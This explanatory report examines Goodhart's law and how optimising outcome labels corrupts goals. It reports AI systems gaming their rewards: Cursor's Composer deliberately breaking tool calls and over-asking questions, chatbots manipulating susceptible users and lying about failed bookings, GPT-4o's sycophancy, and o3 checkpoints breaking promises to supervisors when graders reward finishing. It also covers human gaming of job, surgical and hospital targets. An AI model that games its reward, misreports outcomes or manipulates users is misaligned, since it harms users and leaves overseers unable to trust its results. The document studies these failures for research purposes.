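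How soon stronger selection starts to lower the goal depends on the tails of the goal and the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a goal that lies between fixed limits and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. It estimates that selection can start to do harm once it keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the label and the goal. That threshold is about the top 49 per cent for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for ρ = 0.99. Lowering it to the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply only to that combination of goal and error. When the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm can start far later, and if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the label remains excellent.

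Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which is small when the two models give outputs nearly the same probabilities. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time but, very rarely, produce an output with a hugely inflated score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high, while the penalty stayed close to zero and users got no more benefit than from the original model.

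Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, and a computer search for text with extremely high scores found little. Yet experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had shown true quality declining under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because reward models' errors are not independent of quality.

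Light-tailed errors offer no protection when they depend on the goal. If large errors affect only mediocre candidates, the very highest scores will all belong to mediocre candidates, even when the errors follow a bell curve. The result is worse if the worst candidates have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which optimising the label drives the goal to its minimum, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the goal falls without limit. These cases show that such failures are possible, but they don't show that they are typical. The 13-week contracts do fit the pattern, because they inflate the label most for users who end up in jobs that don't suit them.

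The day-90 label is always 0 or 1, so no single user's label can be wildly wrong and a heavy tail cannot arise. It could arise if the company rewarded the assistant for users' earnings, because one banker's bonus might exceed the combined wages of a hundred nurses. Capping the reward would prevent that, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

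### Ten hours of effort

Raising a label can lower the goal, even if the label is capped and has no random error, when raising it uses up something the goal needs. Suppose the assistant has ten hours to spend on each user. It spends a hours getting the user into any job quickly (speed) and b hours finding out what the user wants and who offers it (fit). The label is a and the goal is √(ab), so a fast placement in an unsuitable job is worth nothing, as is a perfect job that the user never gets.

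| Hours on speed (a, the label) | Hours on fit (b) | Goal, √(ab) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As the assistant goes from an even split to spending all ten hours on speed, the label doubles from 5 to 10 while the goal drops from 5 to 0. Moving the sixth hour to speed lowers the goal by only 0.1, but moving the tenth lowers it by 3. If the assistant starts with one hour on speed, the company has good reason to trust the label, because the label and the goal rise together up to five hours. The company could not tell from the records of that period where the turning point is.

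The fall depends on the fact that speed and fit cannot replace each other. If the goal were the average of a and b, it would stay at 5 however the assistant divided its time. In the three-aspect version of Wang and Huang's model, where each aspect adds to the total separately, the loss approaches 42 per cent as the score becomes the only thing optimised. The fall also depends on the budget being fixed. An assistant with twenty hours could spend fifteen on speed and five on fit and still reach 8.7, well above the best possible in ten hours. Greater ability can therefore make up for a lot of distortion.

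In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure, a pattern that also appears in real incentive schemes. Wang and Huang present their model as an instance of this result. Their addition mainly concerns AI agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Each tool brings at least one new aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, because the agent can use both correctly and still combine them badly. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools bring about 32 aspects and 100 tools bring about 2,575. A company that can check two aspects per tool would cover 62 per cent of them with 10 tools and 8 per cent with 100.

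Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without bound goes further than the proof, because coverage counts all aspects equally and their earlier theorem does not establish the size of the loss.

They label two of their other claims as conjectures. The first is that beyond some level of ability, an agent will start putting effort into making its own evaluation less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. The second is that the people relying on the agent may then be worse off with a more capable agent than with a less capable one. Both conjectures depend on the assumption that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents improve, and the proofs are incomplete.

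### When to stop

If progress towards the goal rises before it falls, developers could stop training near the peak. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when that is possible, using small simulated worlds such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. They gave each world a true reward and a series of increasingly distant proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. That is often enough to matter, but the rewards were random numbers, so the figure does not estimate how often labels designed by people will fail.

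They explain this geometrically, treating all the ways an agent could behave as points in a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. Training moves the agent through the solid in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards improve at first. Eventually the agent reaches a face, such as the ten-hour budget, because it can't do more of everything at once. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

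Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. To use it, a developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its rate away from any face. The threshold is half that rate if θ is 30 degrees, and about 17 per cent of it if θ is 10 degrees.

The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall. If the real angle is larger than the developer's value for θ, the fall can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly, which may be costly.

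Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict how far a general-purpose AI can be optimised before results on the true goal start to fall. People's preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down as a formula, so every training objective leaves something out. Without such a formula, nobody can calculate how the label's errors are distributed, and the tail of that distribution largely determines when the fall begins. They think a harmful fall is plausibly the default outcome, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model.

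The argument assumes that theorems about particular distributions are a fair guide to real training, and that the errors of general-purpose systems probably have heavier tails than the goal. Maier and colleagues give reasons for the second assumption but no measurements. Their proposed safety margin is also hard to set, because they conclude that nobody can locate the point it is meant to stay short of. The job-search company could still notice a fall it had failed to predict, by telephoning 200 users a year later and retraining the assistant if too few were still working as nurses. But that would not help with systems capable enough to resist correction, which worry both Byrnes and Maier and colleagues.

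### An early stand-in for the result

The company might count early interviews rather than wait a year for those telephone calls. Medicine has a well-known example of what can go wrong. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo.

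After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed heart rhythm, but there were 43 of these among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on the placebo.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an early measure that is correlated with better results but makes the results themselves worse. The failure is causal, and it occurred without a long search or heavy optimisation. Extra beats were correlated with a higher risk of death, but the drugs could also trigger dangerous rhythms, which counting extra beats did not reveal. An assistant that books more interviews could do similar damage if the extra interviews are for jobs its users don't want and take up the time they need to apply for nursing posts. To find out, the company would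 need to run a trial like CAST, randomly assigning some users to the old version and counting how many people in each group are working as nurses a year later.

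## How trained systems exploit the way outcomes are recorded

If the job-search company counted interviews, it would have a label within a fortnight. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, usually has a label within an hour of the agent suggesting an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer on its users' behaviour.

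Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated projects. Cursor does this too, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of its model, Composer. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs the new version through a fixed set of tests, including tasks from its own engineers' work, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This short cycle helps because training on an older version's behaviour is more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

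In live comparisons with real users, this training made Composer's edits stay in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often. It reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. But it also taught Composer two ways to raise its reward without helping anyone.

### Leaving the record

Cursor's Composer model calls tools, such as a command that opens a file or runs a program, and some of these calls are malformed and fail. Cursor at first discarded examples with malformed calls from the training data. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

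Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any planning. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example has no effect. On a task that succeeds one time in five, a genuine attempt earns an average of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of the model's possible actions must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewarded them.

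The recorded results then improve as the real ones get worse. For example, an agent might have 50 easy tasks, which it completes 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it completes 20 per cent of the time. If it attempts them all, it succeeds at 45 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, a success rate of 55 per cent. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard tasks, only the easy ones stay in the record. The recorded success rate rises to 90 per cent, while the number of successes falls from 55 to 45.

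Discarded questions could also bias FutureWorld's record, but its forecasting agents had no influence over which questions went unanswered. Cursor discarded examples based on Composer's own output, so Composer could learn to exploit the rule during training.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. With the invented rewards above, a broken call now earns −1 and a genuine attempt at a hard task earns −0.6, so attempting the task is better whenever there is any chance of success. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, reports a related fix. An AI grader had been too lenient about invalid tool use, which contributed to repeated reward collapses. The developers started ending a run as soon as it made a malformed call and giving it zero reward. They also strengthened their checks and shortened the runs, and training then stayed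 stable.

A controlled experiment with a mathematics model shows the effect of dropped labels more clearly. Models that reason at length sometimes hit a limit on the number of tokens they may write, and the system cuts them off before they reach an answer. Developers can score a cut-off response as a failure or leave it out of training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these options in otherwise identical runs with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. It uses a simple identity:

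overall accuracy = share of responses finished × accuracy of finished responses

When the developers left out cut-off responses altogether, the accuracy of finished responses rose, but the model finished fewer and fewer responses and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. The gain also gave the model no advantage over the others when it later had 32,000 tokens to work with. These labels came from checking answers rather than from events in the world, but the arithmetic is the same as for Composer's broken calls.

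Scoring every missing result as a failure also causes problems. In a separate Skywork run that did so, about 40 per cent of responses hit the length limit at first. Over the first 100 steps the model improved mainly by writing less, and the accuracy of the responses it finished dropped sharply before recovering slightly. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving out cut-off responses worked better at a limit of 8,000 tokens, because many were sound answers that had reached the limit before finishing. The advantage shrank at 16,000 tokens and had almost vanished at 24,000. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), leaving them out led to longer responses under a 20,000-token limit but shorter ones under an 8,000-token limit. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor tried leaving out cut-off runs at small scale in its simulated training, saw no benefit and kept them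 in.

The job-search company has to make the same choice about users who never answer its survey, and either rule would distort training. A better option is to call a random sample of those who didn't answer and use the results to estimate how the rest are doing.

### Avoiding the measured act

Composer's other way of gaming its reward left a complete record. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not making the edit. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

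An agent is often right to ask about a vague request, since guessing may lead it to rewrite the wrong file. But a quirk in the reward function for Cursor's Composer meant that asking another question never scored worse than doing the work. Composer's rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model's behaviour and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

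Cursor had earlier rewarded a different system for holding back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

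0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After training with a more elaborate version of this rule, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they typed as much, and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

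A reward of zero for doing nothing made sense for Tab, where silence was a good outcome because a programmer who gets no suggestion carries on typing. The same reward caused trouble in Composer, because someone who asks it to fix a bug and gets a third question in reply still has the bug.

A coding assistant could reach an acceptance rate of nearly 100 per cent by suggesting only closing brackets, so a high rate alone does not show that its suggestions are useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a milder version of this problem with the company's own assistant, Copilot. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to count the characters that users accepted and kept, along with other measures. An early version trained by reinforcement learning instead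 wrote long completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add penalties for unnecessary comments.

### Influencing the person who responds

Most of Cursor's labels depend on whether a person keeps an edit, rejects a suggestion or complains. A system can also get better labels by changing how the person responds. The best evidence for this involves thumbs-ups and similar reactions, which are judgment labels. Outcome labels such as survey answers and return visits have the same weakness because they also record what a person chose to do.

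Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and approved of replies that encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. In a third, the user acted on the chatbot's advice before rating the rest of the conversation.

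Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage drug use and violence, tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and leave out the drawbacks of risky choices. The researchers had chosen settings where they expected harmful behaviour, and every user in these first experiments gave feedback that rewarded it.

In a later experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting were susceptible. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the background information it received, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave the others appropriate advice. This still happened when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

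A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises approval by 0.7 among the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 0.7 among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would reduce average approval by 0.67. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.014, which is a tiny gain, but nothing in the reward offsets it.

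Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of their trips (for instance, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather), which the filter was less likely to catch.

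The chatbot's standard benchmark scores for flattery and toxicity often barely changed even without the safety data, and the difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The experiments involved no real people, so they can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority probably would, and that their 2 per cent result shows that a small minority is enough.

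Meta has tested a milder signal on real users, the heart that people can add to a reply from its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant with a reward that combined these predictions with ratings for helpfulness and safety, giving the predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

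| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Training for hearts therefore taught the model to end conversations. Both versions optimised for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear. Its tone also became more cheerful, which users may well have liked. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, which is little evidence about the other users.

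The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

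OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

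The account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. But it could not have detected the problem from users' approval, because replies that please people tend to earn approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account of 2 May, it also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user tests look good.

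### Taking the label as the aim

None of this behaviour requires a system to know anything about its reward. Training could teach a chatbot to say goodbye in the same way that it teaches one to use commas. A model that can reason about how its developers score it might instead learn a general rule of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. It could then apply the rule to a grader it had not encountered in training.

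This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents the preferences were the other way round. If f is the first style, the measure is

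grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near 0, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 1, or 100 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, so none of the four is the model that OpenAI released. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The versions' choices changed little in conflicts between the other parties, which suggests that the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

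In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
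|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent case. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it more honest than the early version. When it believed the opposite, it was much less honest than the early version. A test that it believed was scoring honesty would therefore give a misleadingly good result.

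Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. The more thoroughly trained model, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap of 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

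The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it did not show that a model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which started out leaning towards the grader.

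The graders in these experiments were automated systems that score code, so the results are only indirect evidence about outcome labels. In the job-search case, the two kinds of assistant would act differently if they read that the payroll match had started to count agency nurses. An assistant that had drifted away from agency nursing through trial and error would not change its recommendations until the company retrained it. A reward-seeking assistant would start recommending agency jobs at once, and would stop if it read that the match had broken.

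Correcting such a model is also harder than closing a loophole. If developers penalise it for one kind of cheating, it may learn only that this grader penalises that kind. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a user's action and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempt to cheat is in effect a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

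Simulations hide a lot of cheating. *Maco-RL* describes an early run in which models found copies of the correct code that the developers had left within reach. This happened in 12 per cent of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a positive reward. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and try out tricks there. When a model works on a customer's unfixed bug, there is no correct code to find, and the customer will probably notice if the program still crashes.

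Cursor's two cases fit the argument less well. A user whose agent keeps issuing broken commands may notice and complain, but Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands, so the complaint could not affect training. Cursor found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits. A single user who gets an unnecessary question cannot tell that Composer is asking more questions every day.

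The share of users who must notice a shortcut before training stops reinforcing it depends on how much reward the shortcut adds when users miss it. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward when the user misses it and subtracts 1 when the user spots it. The average reward rises as long as fewer than one user in 11 spots it. Professional programmers might easily catch a function that returns the wrong answer. Far fewer would catch a security hole or a test that checks nothing, particularly in the hour before Cursor collects its label. An edit with a security hole can stay in the codebase for years, and it is labeled a success.

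Users may also welcome something that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. In the main sample, some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and some people may simply like handing over decisions. But a developer who relied on thumbs-ups would not have identified the risky conversations.

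Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it by definition produces a better model. That is correct, but whether the reward does capture what users want is in dispute. A reward that captured everything users want would have no loopholes, and Cursor has already had to close two loopholes in its reward.

Fixing loopholes as they appear is still worthwhile, as long as someone keeps looking for new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested whether a single thorough repair would be enough. The researchers collected the tricks that a language model had used against a learned reward model, turned them into about 15,000 corrective training examples, and added these to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model could still be exploited, mostly through different tricks. They concluded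 that detecting and penalising new tricks throughout training is better, which is close to what Cursor does by hand.

Cursor expects its agents to work for longer without supervision, and users to return every few hours to judge a finished piece of work. These longer runs should reveal some failures that nobody would notice in a single edit. They will also give Cursor fewer labels, and leave users with much more code to check before deciding whether to keep it.

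## How people and organisations exploit outcome measures

A real job-training programme, which involved no AI, used a measure similar to the job-search company's label. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA), more than 620 local centres in the United States trained people on low incomes to raise their long-term earnings. Because those earnings take years to observe, the Department of Labor scored each centre mainly on the share of its trainees who had a job on the day it closed their case. Centres that beat a set standard got a modest budget increase. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the centres learned to exploit this measure and how the department kept changing it.

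### Choosing the day

Under an earlier programme, centres could close a case whenever they liked, and some kept trainees enrolled for two or three years after the last contact. The department responded by making centres close a case once 90 days had passed without any training. Centres could still choose when to close a case within that limit. On average, they chose the timing that was best for them, closing the case at once if the trainee had a job and otherwise waiting until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out.

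In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. The records were true, but about a quarter of those employed when their case closed no longer had that job three months later. A centre that waited to close a case could count a short job without having to report that it had ended.

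Centres also chose which year to count their failures in. For example, a centre with a standard of 64 per cent might have closed 200 cases by the last day of the year, with another 30 trainees having finished their courses without finding work. It can close those 30 cases now or hold some over to the next year.

| Employed, out of 200 closed cases | Unemployed trainees counted this year | Final employment rate |
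|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 65.2% |
| 134 | 9 | 64.1% |
| 110 | 30 | 47.8% |

With 134 successes, the centre can count only nine unemployed trainees without falling below its standard, so it holds the other 21 over to the next year. With 110, it will miss the standard anyway, so it counts all 30 and starts the next year with none held over. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the real records, where centres far above or far below their standard closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year.

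The practice seems to have harmed trainees as well as distorting the figures, which a department could correct by subtracting 11 points if it knew every centre had inflated its rate by that much. Trainees' earnings rose least at the centres that inflated their rates most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people who trained in June gained less than others. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the figures took staff time away from training. A badly run centre might both teach poorly and chase its numbers, which could explain the difference between centres but not why June was worse.

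A model trained on these records would give the average trainee a 58 per cent chance of work, though only 47 per cent had a job when their training ended. If two courses taught equally well but only one had staff who timed their cases carefully, the model would rate that course higher.

In 1990 the department began to measure employment over the three months after a centre closed a case. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers about the change, and nine of the eleven who answered these questions said their staff had started to monitor people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes during those months, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the managers said they offered no placement or counselling after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but it also resembles the 13-week contracts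 that the job-search assistant learned to recommend.

### Choosing the people

A centre can also raise its employment rate by enrolling people who would have found work without it. Critics of the American programme called this cream-skimming. According to another chapter in Heckman and colleagues, it did happen, but eligibility rules, people's own choices and lack of information also affected who took part. Cream-skimming wastes money only if the people a centre prefers gain less from training than the people it leaves out, which is much harder to show than that cream-skimming occurs.

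Gaming sometimes seems to do little damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch job-placement contracts as the government moved from paying partly to paying entirely by results. Providers selected easier clients and gamed the contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to get more of the readily employable clients into jobs, though the jobs did not last any longer.

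Heart surgery provides stronger evidence of harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that listed death rates after coronary bypass operations by hospital and later by surgeon. Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) pointed out that those studies covered only patients who had the operation, whom surgeons choose. They therefore also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

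Using national records from 1987 to 1994, Dranove and colleagues compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Bypass patients in the two states became 2.4 to 5.3 per cent less ill by comparison, judging by their use of hospitals in the year before surgery, but heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses on healthier heart attack patients, whose outcomes did not improve. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. The evidence on deaths in this group was mixed. Yet when the researchers looked only at people who had surgery, as the earlier studies had, the death rate within a year appeared to fall by about 1 percentage point.

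Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 per cent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 6 per cent die. The overall death rate is 2 per cent. If the surgeon replaces 10 of the sicker patients with healthier ones, the rate falls to 1.5 per cent, although the surgeon is no better at operating. The figures no longer include the 10 patients who were turned away, so any deaths among them are not counted.

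These results cover only the first few years, and the report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. The link between the worse outcomes and surgeons' choices is less certain than the worse outcomes themselves. When Dranove and colleagues allowed for a separate long-run trend in the two states, the worse outcomes remained but the changes in treatment largely disappeared.

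### Targets in English hospitals

Targets can bring real improvements and still corrupt the records. From 2001 the English health department gave every hospital and ambulance trust a public star rating based on about 50 measures, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, which did not adopt it. By March 2003, officially, almost none of the patients on English waiting lists for a first planned admission had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

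Some trusts met their targets in ways that did patients no good. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Some records showed a jump in the number of calls reached in just under eight minutes and a drop just above that. Some emergency departments, which had to deal with patients within four hours, left them queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result.

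Patient surveys suggest that emergency departments improved, but by less than hospitals reported. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of the patients surveyed said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues later found that the targets did cut real waiting times. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the regime worked and wrote that waits fell "sharply and steadily".

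Even so, a successful target can produce poor training data. If a developer trained a model on the ambulance records to decide where to station vehicles, the model would learn to treat areas with "corrected" times as already well served.

### Adjusting for difficult cases

The usual remedy for patient selection is risk adjustment. An analyst estimates how many of a surgeon's patients would die, given their age and illnesses, and compares that estimate with the number who did. The estimate is higher for a surgeon who takes difficult cases, so that surgeon should not look worse for taking them.

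New York's report cards adjusted for how sick patients were, but Dranove and colleagues explain why surgeons could still gain from avoiding sick patients. A surgeon can see more than the analyst can, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is, and can pick the milder cases from a group that the formula treats as equal. A model trained on the results would then underestimate the risk of surgery for a typical diabetic. Outcomes for very sick patients are also less predictable, so a surgeon with few cases may not want to risk their reputation on them, even if the adjustment is right on average.

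Risk adjustment can also give people a new number to inflate. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each older American they cover. The payment rises with the member's risk score, which depends on the diagnoses the insurer reports. Insurers would have a strong reason to avoid sick people without this adjustment, but it also gives them a reason to record as many diagnoses as they can.

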